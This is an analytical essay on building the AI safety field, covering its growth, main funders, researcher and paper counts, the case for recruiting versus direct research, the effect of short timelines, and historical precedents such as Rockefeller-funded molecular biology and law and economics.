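# Field-building strategy for AI safety and its critics

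## What field-building is and how large the AI safety field has become

AI safety is work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Technical researchers study what happens inside models, train them to behave as intended, and test whether they can be provoked into dangerous behaviour. Others work on law, policy and the conduct of the companies that build the models. Field-building is the effort to increase the number of capable people doing this work by recruiting students and established researchers, training them, bringing them together, placing them in jobs and paying for all of it. Funders also call it capacity-building. Research, policy and engineering aimed at the risk itself is called direct work.

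80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts activities such as student groups, conferences, shared offices, career advice, grantmaking, podcasts, and fellowships as field-building. Fellowships are supported training placements that last some months, usually with a mentor and a project. Some jobs combine field-building with direct work, such as that of a professor who publishes safety research and trains dozens of students.

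### How the field grew

Before 2015 the field consisted of a few writers and a handful of institutes. The best-known writers were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped start the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005. Philanthropists began funding the field substantially in about 2015, and university research groups followed, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. From about 2020 student groups and training programmes multiplied. MATS, now a leading fellowship for safety researchers, began in 2021 as a part-time project of Stanford students, and BlueDot Impact started its introductory online courses at about the same time. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI attracted mass interest. Within two years Britain, the United States and the European Union each had a government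 office for AI safety or oversight. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organizations, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through safety research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 through other kinds of fellowships.

Most technical AI safety groups are recent. Of the roughly seventy listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), five existed before 2015 and more than fifty were founded in 2020 or later.

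Two overlapping communities supplied many of the early recruits. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement for doing the most good with the resources available, and some of its members concluded early on that this meant working on AI. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started for people who wanted to reason better. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan novel at 14, found LessWrong and EA through it, joined the EA group at Cambridge, and took up AI safety after expecting to go into finance. By 2021, EA had about 2,000 highly engaged members, some 450 of whom worked on AI safety, according to figures in McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). McAleese counted only 400 people in the entire field a year later, so the two counts must be based on different standards,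 but they suggest that much of the field was EA at the time. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker in this area, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many more people came through EA before 2023 and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

Critics hold these origins against the field. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace its intellectual lineage to eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) builds on that argument to explain why safety researchers treat extinction as a catastrophe and leave racial discrimination to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. The link to eugenics is hard to test, but the division of labour between the two fields is easier, and Silva and Oduro counted a large number of published papers to look for it.

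How much of the growth did anyone bring about on purpose? People also came because AI had become impossible to ignore, and many would have come without a fellowship or a student group to bring them. 80,000 Hours grants that the rise of language models accounts for some of the growth but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. Its main evidence is a 2023 survey by Bergal's team of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, with no list to choose from, 60% named a programme or organization that the team was funding. That is a high figure, though Bergal concedes that the funder ran the survey itself and found some of the respondents through the very organizations in question. It also mostly captures influences from 2020 to 2022. So it is decent evidence that deliberate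 recruitment mattered when few outsiders had heard of AI safety, and it says very little about the years since ChatGPT, when most of the growth took place. (80,000 Hours, for its part, is one of the organizations that the team funds, and one of those that respondents named most often.)

### Who pays

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a project that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched in 2011. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away across all causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, which also notes that the founders and many early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism. Other donors now matter more than they did. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*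 says they provided over $200 million of the year's giving and presents the new name as a sign of that change.

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has risen steeply. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the programme reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is moving quickly partly because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years off, and partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use their money well.

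A large part of this goes to field-building. When Bergal described the capacity-building team, its 11 staff made up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. It covers global catastrophic risks in general but now works mostly on AI. If nearly all of its grants fall within the $351 million, about two-fifths of that money went to field-building.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest from 2026, lists Coefficient Giving alongside the other large funders. Its figure for Coefficient Giving's 2025 grantmaking is higher than the organization's own because it totals all public grants from two of the organization's funds.

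| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

The figures in the table are best guesses. The Longview forecast, for example, doubles the figure for the first half of the year, and a grant that passes from one funder to another may be counted twice. The table also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff. With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving accounted for more than 70% of the 2025 total and would account for about 56% in 2026. Most people who run a training programme or a student group still depend on a few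 dozen grantmakers, mainly those at one organization.

### Counting the people

McAleese made the field's two most cited headcounts because one extra person is likely to add more when fewer people already work on a problem. Both counts use full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. The 2022 count defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded topics such as self-driving cars and bias. McAleese listed the organizations doing such work and estimated the size of each from staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and questions to people who worked there. A separate entry of about 80 covered independent researchers and students, whom McAleese found mostly by going through the authors on a specialist forum. The total was 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 others (range 41 to 203), which McAleese rounded up to 300 and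 100.

The 2025 count, made by much the same method, was about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all. McAleese told readers that the number for each organization is an intuitive guess based on looking at its team page and output. The guesses for the large AI companies are low: 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, and 15 at OpenAI. They cover only teams that work on safety full time, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

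Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year. The curves McAleese fitted to the technical data rise more slowly, by 24% a year for organizations and 21% for FTEs. Much of the gap arises because the 40% covers the whole field, including the non-technical side, which grew fivefold (about 71% a year) while the technical side doubled (26% a year). The curves also start in 2010, so they include a slow decade that lowers the average.

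The rest comes from a simplifying assumption in the model. McAleese gave every organization its 2025 size in each year since its founding, so the model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. Overcounting the early years makes later growth look too slow. One reader who had been around in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing such research then, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed and attributed the difference to this assumption. The 2022 analysis instead assumed that each organization grew linearly from zero, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year.

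The 40% figure is also weak, because the second list was more thorough than the first. The AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society contribute 48 FTEs to the 2025 total, and all three existed in 2022 but were not on the earlier list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence went from 4 to 25, and hiring seems unlikely to explain all of that. Some of the apparent growth in policy staff therefore comes from McAleese searching more thoroughly and using a broader definition. Some is plainly real, since the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs on the list, did not exist in 2022. For technical researchers, the estimates of 21, 26 and 28% are close enough to suggest growth somewhere in the twenties. For non-technical staff, it's hard to say more than that growth was fast.

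Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21 to 40% from the 2025 total would give about 1,300 to 1,500 FTEs, but some evidence suggests that the 2025 total was too low. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students alone hold full-time AI safety jobs. It seems likelier that the field is much larger than 1,100, or that BlueDot defines AI safety jobs more loosely, than that BlueDot's alumni make up most of the field. A reader of the 2025 analysis had also noticed that McAleese's revisions always went upward, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. For the AI companies, Olson (2026) estimated roughly in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

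The field is training 2,300 fellows in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found working in it in 2025. But a fellowship lasts months and many fellows have yet to find a job, so this number doesn't establish the field's size. At three months each, the fellows would amount to about 575 full-time equivalents.

### Counting the papers

Publication counts offer a check that does not depend on guesses about team size. Silva and Oduro analyzed the 69,290 main-track papers with usable abstracts accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and then to recheck the safety candidates and drop those in which safety was only a minor topic. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in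 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Because the conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, the share of papers on safety is a better measure of growth, and it rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety if its main subject was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They classed work on making narrow systems robust as reliability, and normally classed work on social bias in language models as ethics. The labels are usable but rough. When a second model disagreed with the first, a human judge sided with the original label 73% of the time. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This fits Silva and Oduro's complaint about the field, though their sorting rule produces part of the gap.

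*Brainrot* (2026), which uses a wider definition of safety and examined an overlapping set of conferences, counts about 600 safety papers in 2022, already 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, about 12%. By this count, safety was an established research topic before ChatGPT and has since grown only somewhat faster than AI research as a whole. The rapid growth is in the narrower kind of safety research, and it is uneven across topics. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Scheming, control, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk, which are much closer to the catastrophes that recruiters talk about, account for 28 papers in six years, though a good deal of this work appears in reports and forum posts, which conference counts exclude.

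Much of the field's growth may not have been deliberate. Technical staff at safety organizations doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers, narrowly defined, increased eightfold in just the last two of those years. A large share of the new papers probably came from machine learning researchers outside safety organizations, who took up the subject once language models had made it interesting, fundable or useful to their careers. It's also possible that staff at safety organizations began to publish far more, or to send to conferences what they used to post online.

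## Choosing between building the field and doing the research

Many people who could do good safety research could also recruit and train others to do it, but they have to divide their time between the two. The usual argument for recruiting, called the multiplier argument, is that an hour spent bringing others into the field yields more than an hour of direct work. In the simplest version, from Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a researcher can do a little direct work or use the same time to try to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for life. If the friend agrees, the researcher has almost doubled their own lifetime impact.

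### The multiplier argument as a formula

Friends don't always agree, and some would have joined anyway. A fuller version of the argument allows for this and measures the yield of recruiting in years of the recruiter's own direct work:

N × Δp × (v − a) × T

- N is the number of people reached.
- Δp is the change in each person's probability of entering the field. Someone who was going to enter anyway adds nothing, however much they enjoyed the course.
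- v is the value of a year of a recruit's work, where a year of the recruiter's own direct work counts as 1. It can be negative, since 80,000 Hours warns that recruits may do a bad job or alienate potential allies, and some end up making AI more powerful instead of safer.
- a is the value, on the same scale, of what the recruit would otherwise have done with the year.
- T is the number of years the recruit works in the field. For people who would have entered later anyway, only the time saved counts. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety brought the decision to take it seriously forward by about six months.

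Recruiting beats direct work when the result is larger than the number of years spent recruiting. In Bergal's example, N, Δp and v are all 1, a is 0 and T is a whole career. Real programmes do worse than this on every term except N.

80,000 Hours uses BlueDot Impact as an example. BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those 1,000 about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of its seven team members.

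The assumed 10% applies only to the people who joined. About 14% of BlueDot's students now work in the field, and on this assumption about 13% would have done so without the course. Δp is therefore only about 1.4 percentage points across all students. This figure is assumed, not measured, and the answer depends heavily on it.

The table repeats the calculation with a 1% effect and with recruits who are half as productive as BlueDot's staff would have been in direct work. Seven people working for five years provide 35 years of labour, and the last column shows how long each additional recruit would have to stay in the field to make up for it. Setting a at zero assumes that the recruits would otherwise have done nothing of value.

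| Assumed effect | Recruits' productivity | Careers' worth of work | Per staff member | Stay needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | equal | 100 | 14 | 4 months |
| 10% | half | 50 | 7 | 8 months |
| 1% | equal | 10 | 1.4 | 3.5 years |
| 1% | half | 5 | 0.7 | 7 years |

With a 10% effect, BlueDot looks well worth the effort on almost any view. With a 1% effect, it is still worthwhile if recruits stay for decades, but not if they stay for three years. The 35-year figure is also rough, because the team may have been smaller at first and the figure leaves out the outside facilitators who help teach the courses.

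There is also a gap between this calculation and the decision a particular person faces. Someone thinking of joining BlueDot needs to know what an eighth employee would add, and the average for the first seven may be a poor guide. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gives some relevant figures in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Applications from would-be fellows are growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, but the number of researchers MATS puts to work is growing only 1.25-fold. One more person drumming up applicants would therefore add little. Kidd concludes that the field is short of training programmes and of people to found them, which would make an extra founder very valuable. But the same figures would appear if the shortage were of jobs, or of applicants worth training. (Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder.)

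### Who should switch

Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many of the marginal hires at larger research and policy organizations could found a capacity-building organization or help set the strategy of a new one, and would do more good that way. A marginal hire is someone the employer would have turned down if it had had one fewer place. Examples of these larger organizations include Apollo Research, METR, RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

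Bergal has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work and presents the claim as an intuition, based partly on experience as a grantmaker. In 2021 Bergal split the week between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants, then moved to capacity-building full time because it seemed several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have since improved a good deal.

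When a marginal hire leaves, the employer loses the difference between that person and the next applicant. Bergal's claim is easy to accept if that difference is small, but 80,000 Hours reports that it is often large. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants of whom only a few are suitable, and those few tend to get several offers.

Field-building organizations seem to have an even harder time hiring, though. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when hiring someone to help run it. 80,000 Hours suggests this is partly because field-building has lower median pay than technical work, impresses fewer people outside AI safety, and is harder to leave for direct work than to enter from it. Kidd adds that researchers get more status. These are reasons for an individual to avoid the work, but they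 don't make it less useful. So the shortage is decent evidence for Bergal's view, at least for people who would be good at the job.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the lab Redwood Research, told Bergal that he didn't know how many of these hires could found or steer such an organization, but that those who could should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. Redwood mostly does the research, while MATS trains people to do it. It was very unclear to him which had worked better, but he thought MATS was at least competitive and said that a rule of thumb against joining MATS early had been "wrecked by posterity". His view carries some weight because he runs the other organization, but it is one person's impression, and Bergal sought out supportive views.

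The two approaches also depend on each other. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that the field does too little capacity-building, but he emphasizes that researchers should do more of it alongside their research. MATS could not run without working researchers as mentors. Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research after a MATS fellowship, says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and also credits the encouragement of his mentor there, Evan Hubinger. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, thinks that a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub at a student retreat probably led to the job. Such a conversation takes little of a senior researcher's time, and a full-time recruiter could not have offered the same one. For people already doing good research, Greenblatt's advice seems easier to defend than switching entirely to field-building.

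A related worry is that some field-builders do no research. A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the best organizations in the field had founders who also wrote a lot and understood the field's problems well, and that MATS suffers because almost none of its staff do the kind of work they cultivate. Kidd answered that founders should test their ideas on other people, but can do so without publishing original research.

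Good work sometimes attracts people to the field without separate recruiting. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that probably first introduced many policymakers to the subject. Research organizations seem to have been less effective at this. In Bergal's 2023 survey, only 9 of the 329 respondents listed Redwood among their main influences, and 7 of those named its training bootcamps. This is weak evidence because Redwood was about two years old then, but it does not suggest that research recruits well without help.

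### Recruiters who recruit recruiters

In the mid-2010s some effective altruists began to warn of a "meta trap", in which a movement focuses so much on multipliers that it becomes very good at growing and does little else. A donor might pay someone to find mentors for student organizers, who recruit students, who one day do research. If each of those four steps works 70% of the time, the whole chain works about 24% of the time. The expected value may still be high, but a longer chain can fail in more places, and its failures take longer to notice. A recruit who becomes a recruiter adds no value until someone further down the chain does direct work, so a long chain can look successful for years before any of that work gets done.

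Nobody proposes a field made up entirely of recruiters, so the objection matters only if field-building already takes too large a share of people or money. It isn't taking too many people. According to 80,000 Hours, most participants so far in Kairos's fellowship for people building university groups have gone into research anyway. Whether it takes too much money is less clear, since it may have received about two-fifths of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. Funders therefore have more reason to worry about the trap than young researchers do.

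### Other causes and shared credit

It is easy to forget the term a, the value of what recruits would otherwise have done. Neel Nanda would otherwise have worked in finance, which most people who care about AI risk would value at close to zero. But one reader of Bergal's post asked why someone who has spent ten years feeding the homeless, or who has experience in public health, should move to AI safety. The reader had met dozens of people in that position who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills.

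Another reader replied that the field needs operations staff, managers and communicators as well as researchers, and said they knew of two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The reply also described how Kairos words its decision emails to nudge people whose strengths may lie elsewhere towards other options. That is a sensible precaution, but the two doctors' success does not show what public health lost. If the work a recruit gives up is half as valuable as the new work, the yield halves, and if it is more valuable than the new work, recruiting does harm. That ratio depends on how much more important AI risk is than other problems, so people who disagree about that will value the same programme differently.

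Credit for a career is also hard to assign, because several programmes usually contributed to it. Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and later a grant for safety research, a place at MATS and philanthropic money to start Apollo. If each of these was necessary for Apollo to exist, it is unclear whether each should get full credit for it.

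*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* argues that several parties can each claim the full impact of a shared result, provided nobody adds the claims together. In its example, a donor gives $1 million to effective charities after one organization persuades her to give and another tells her where. If any of the three had been missing, the money would not have gone there, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their joint impact is also $1 million, not $3 million, because it is measured against a world in which all three are missing, while each individual impact is measured against a world in which only that party is.

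This is correct, but it can mislead funders. Suppose a student group, a course and a fellowship each spend $40,000 on a recruit whose work is worth $100,000, and the recruit would not have joined the field without all three. Each can truthfully report $2.50 of value per dollar, even though together they spent $120,000 to get work worth $100,000.

Some readers of the essay preferred the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. When four parties are all necessary, each joins last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit and the shares add up to the total. The essay's author objected that these shares are a poor guide to deciding whether to contribute. If a small contribution will make a project succeed, the person making it should care about the whole benefit, however many others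 contributed before.

Both sides have a point, but their arguments apply to different decisions. Someone choosing a job can usually take the other programmes as given and ask what their own work would add. Coefficient Giving funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups, so it needs to compare the total cost of these programmes with the careers they produce together.

### If little time is left

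Everything so far has assumed that recruits have long careers ahead of them. But many people in AI safety have short timelines, meaning they expect AI to match or exceed human experts within a few years. Short timelines reduce T, and they reduce a recruit's T by more than the recruiter's, because the recruiter could start direct work today.

Suppose a researcher gives up a year of research to recruit one equally good person, who then needs a year of training. If AI systems take over the research in ten years, the recruit contributes eight years of work in exchange for the one lost. If they take over in three years, the recruit contributes one year, which only makes up for the loss, and if they take over in two, the recruit contributes nothing.

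A reader of Bergal's post expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028. The reader guessed that about half of the people starting in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with the best AI systems, whose research ability would grow faster than theirs. The reader would already be giving less priority to the early stages of the funnel. Even directing a team of AI agents might not keep newcomers useful, since an AI agent could soon do that job better than a person who knows little about safety.

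One commenter on the post argued that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work within a year, so most capacity-building still looks good even on very short timelines. The commenter made an exception for work with much younger people, such as high-school students, though another reader had seen even some of them become useful that quickly. Bergal's testimonials include a few fast starts. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp before helping to teach it, and the teaching led to an internship at Redwood. But Bergal cherry-picked the testimonials, as the post says, and Hobbhahn, whose fellowship led so quickly to Apollo, had been preparing for years. These examples don't show how long the typical recruit takes, which matters more here than how long the quickest ones take.

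Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that outreach to high-school and college students is much less valuable in the 2027 world. Longer timelines give researchers time to train other researchers, so recruitment can produce many times more work than it takes. The note estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, a community grows by a fifth to a half in two years, and to between 2.6 and 9 times its original size in ten.

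Some recruitment is still worthwhile if time is short. Forethought expects a shortage of people rather than money in the 2027 world, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. It thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field well should probably concentrate on short-timeline scenarios. By the same reasoning, an experienced engineer or official who could contribute within months would be worth recruiting even now, with the end of 2027 about a year away, but a first-year student mostly would not be unless timelines turn out to be longer. Since nobody knows how long timelines are, a field-builder has reason to spread the effort, but to devote less of it to students than the programmes of the early 2020s did.

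In the discussion of Bergal's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the assumption that newcomers matter mainly as researchers. He argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the danger. He also values building tools that help countries and companies coordinate. A newcomer who will never outdo an AI system at research could still do much of this. The reader with the 2028 forecast agreed that the worry applied much less to policy and communications, but thought that people who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

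If Habryka is right, short timelines weaken the multiplier argument less than they first appear to, but much existing field-building prepares people for the wrong work, since about 2,000 of the 2,300 fellows in training this year are preparing for research. Demand within research may also be shifting. Kidd thinks AI is starting to replace or supplement "iterators", who run experiments within an established research agenda and make up most of the people MATS trains. He expects organizations to want more "amplifiers", who manage and multiply the work of others, and perhaps more people who can come up with new agendas.

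## What earlier efforts to build scientific fields can teach

Philanthropists have been paying people to build new fields of research for about a century. When Coefficient Giving was starting to fund AI safety, Luke Muehlhauser, one of its staff, reviewed this history to see what had worked, and wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He looked for fields that had good written histories and resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016, and settled on bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberal economics, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

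His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. The methods include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres for academic fields, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy movements. He also found that fields differ enormously in who paid for them, how actively the funders steered them, and how much of their growth came from outside events.

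Muehlhauser's study is best read as the first impressions of a well-read outsider. He read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories, but bioethics was the only field he studied fairly thoroughly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warns that his impressions of every field except bioethics are especially likely to be mistaken.

### Molecular biology

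Molecular biology, which is not one of Muehlhauser's cases, is a popular example of a science that a foundation created. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematics professor from Wisconsin, to run its natural sciences division. He had roughly $2 million a year to spend, a large percentage of all the money available for research in the United States, according to *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987). Weaver thought biology would advance fastest if it borrowed the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry.

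In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments. One board granted $16 million for the natural sciences, of which 1.6% went directly to research. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976) describes how Weaver replaced this with grants for specific projects, of about $6,700 a year and usually for three years. The projects usually applied a physical technique to a biological problem and brought physical scientists and biologists together. Harold Urey and a group at Columbia used heavy water to study living things, and Niels Bohr and two colleagues used radioactive isotopes. The Svedberg, in Sweden, developed the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them at great speed, and Rockefeller grants later paid for several of the first ones in America. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects.

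Weaver also funded fellowships and small grants to former fellows in their first jobs. Max Delbrück, a physicist who moved into biology, received Rockefeller support from 1937 until the mid-1940s. Thirty years later, he told Weaver that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without it.

Weaver looked for fields with some past success, so that results would come soon, and a lot of undeveloped potential. He mostly stayed out of nutrition because government agencies and drug companies already supported it. He also passed over biophysics, which had few departments or recognized leaders. Building it up would have meant endowing chairs, constructing laboratories and recruiting people systematically, and the foundation was unwilling to do that in 1938. Weaver noted that able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession with so little chance of a permanent job. Although he is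 celebrated as a field-builder, he mostly redirected fields that already had departments and jobs, and he declined this chance to build one from scratch.

Weaver decided which scientists got money and for what, but he couldn't control the economy or his trustees. His first plan included earth science and psychology, and in 1934 he was still promising the trustees a new "science of Man" that might reveal how to breed superior people. The Depression and the trustees' doubts forced him to drop most of this. Kohler thinks the cuts helped, because they left a coherent programme with a single theme. Weaver began calling that theme molecular biology in 1938.

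It is unclear whether molecular biology would have grown without Weaver. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, a forum post that recommends an essay on Weaver, credits him and the Rockefeller Foundation with having "basically created the field". To support this, the post notes that 15 of the 18 people who won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965 for work connected with molecular biology had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before the prize. The long delay is good evidence that Weaver wasn't just backing scientists who were already famous. But the statistic leaves out everyone he funded who won nothing. And if one foundation supplied a large share of a country's research money, many of that country's best biologists would have received some of it no matter who chose the recipients.

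Historians are more cautious. Kohler writes that there was "nothing novel" about Weaver's idea, since geneticists, embryologists and physicists were already promoting it. Kay, in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, says the grants helped merge several sciences into a new discipline, but also credits wartime research and the scientists who fled Nazi Germany. Pnina Abir-Am made the sharpest challenge in 1982. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), she argued that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods but did little to create the discipline, which emerged in the 1960s. Four historians each published a reply.

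The dates support Abir-Am's case. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the programme from 1933 to 1951, and says that government and industry were funding the field on a larger scale by the 1950s. Without the programme, molecular biology would probably still have arrived, but some years later. Kohler still credits the programme with training many of the biochemists of the late 1930s who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and speeding up that training was a substantial achievement.

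### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and was mainstream in American law schools by the 1980s. The standard history is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser thought might be the most impressive book he consulted.

Much of the early growth came from one law professor, Henry Manne. He raised money for several-week seminars that taught economics to law professors, and then for similar training for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including two future Supreme Court justices, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Manne also started a fellowship that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic jobs.

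The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative grantmaker, learned about law and economics from Manne. In the early 1980s it began funding programmes in the field at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more opened Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for what Teles calls the most successful intellectual movement in law of the previous thirty years.

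Law and economics was cheap to build partly because its ideas were so easy to apply. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy, as elsewhere, a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Professors and judges came to Manne's seminars because they found them interesting. The professional networks that formed there were a by-product, and Teles thinks the seminars would have worked less well if networking had been their aim.

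Olin's money helped establish law and economics at Yale, but Olin couldn't control what the professors there concluded. As the field became mainstream, moderate liberals came to dominate it instead of the free-marketeers Olin preferred, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics*. Manne kept more control by building up the law school at George Mason University as an explicitly libertarian institution, an approach that Crooked Timber (2009) contrasts with Olin's. However, his approach shaped only one school, which was less prestigious than Yale.

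Law and economics might well have spread without Olin. The subject was already growing when the foundation arrived, and the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) discusses Teles's account alongside two others that emphasize different causes. Still, the same movement provides good evidence that strategy matters. In the 1970s conservative donors spent millions of dollars on public-interest law firms that won few important cases. The firms were organized by region and depended on local businesses, which dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report on the failures for the Scaife Foundation. Donors changed course, and two firms founded in 1989 and 1991 were far better at bringing significant cases before the Supreme Court.

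The later firms also worked in a more favorable political climate, so their success can't all be credited to Horowitz's advice. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, links the movement's rise to the decline of the New Deal political order and to the Reagan Revolution.

### Cryonics and nanotechnology

Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. The practice began in the 1960s, but by the mid-2010s companies had preserved only about 250 people. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build almost anything by placing individual atoms. Like cryonics, it has attracted little funding or scientific attention.

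Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both had courted a popular audience before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly believed it was bringing in a lot of money.

Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, fought back against cryonics. They repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, stopping only when threatened with a lawsuit. They changed the bylaws of their professional society to keep cryonicists out, and urged California's funeral board to shut cryonics down. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. This account comes from Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, who may be biased.

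When the US government began funding nanotechnology on a large scale in the early 2000s, it largely excluded Drexler, who had spent years promoting the idea, so his critics did not need to shut anything down. The money went to established researchers for more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now mean by nanotechnology.

The founders of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology controlled their own message, and donors kept their small organizations running. But they could not make scientists in neighbouring fields accept them, or stop others from using their vocabulary. More tact toward those scientists might not have helped much. Nobody has revived a frozen person or built Drexler's assemblers, and Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about feasibility may fully explain the slow growth of both fields.

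The successful fields also suggest that a new field can succeed despite being rude to established ones. According to Rees, Weaver complained that the biological literature lacked really good ideas. Baird recalled colleagues publishing articles that called everything in family law "100 percent wrong", to which the experts would reply that they were only 80 percent wrong. Both groups prospered because they had results and money. Antagonizing other fields seems most dangerous for a field that lacks both.

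### How well the precedents fit AI safety

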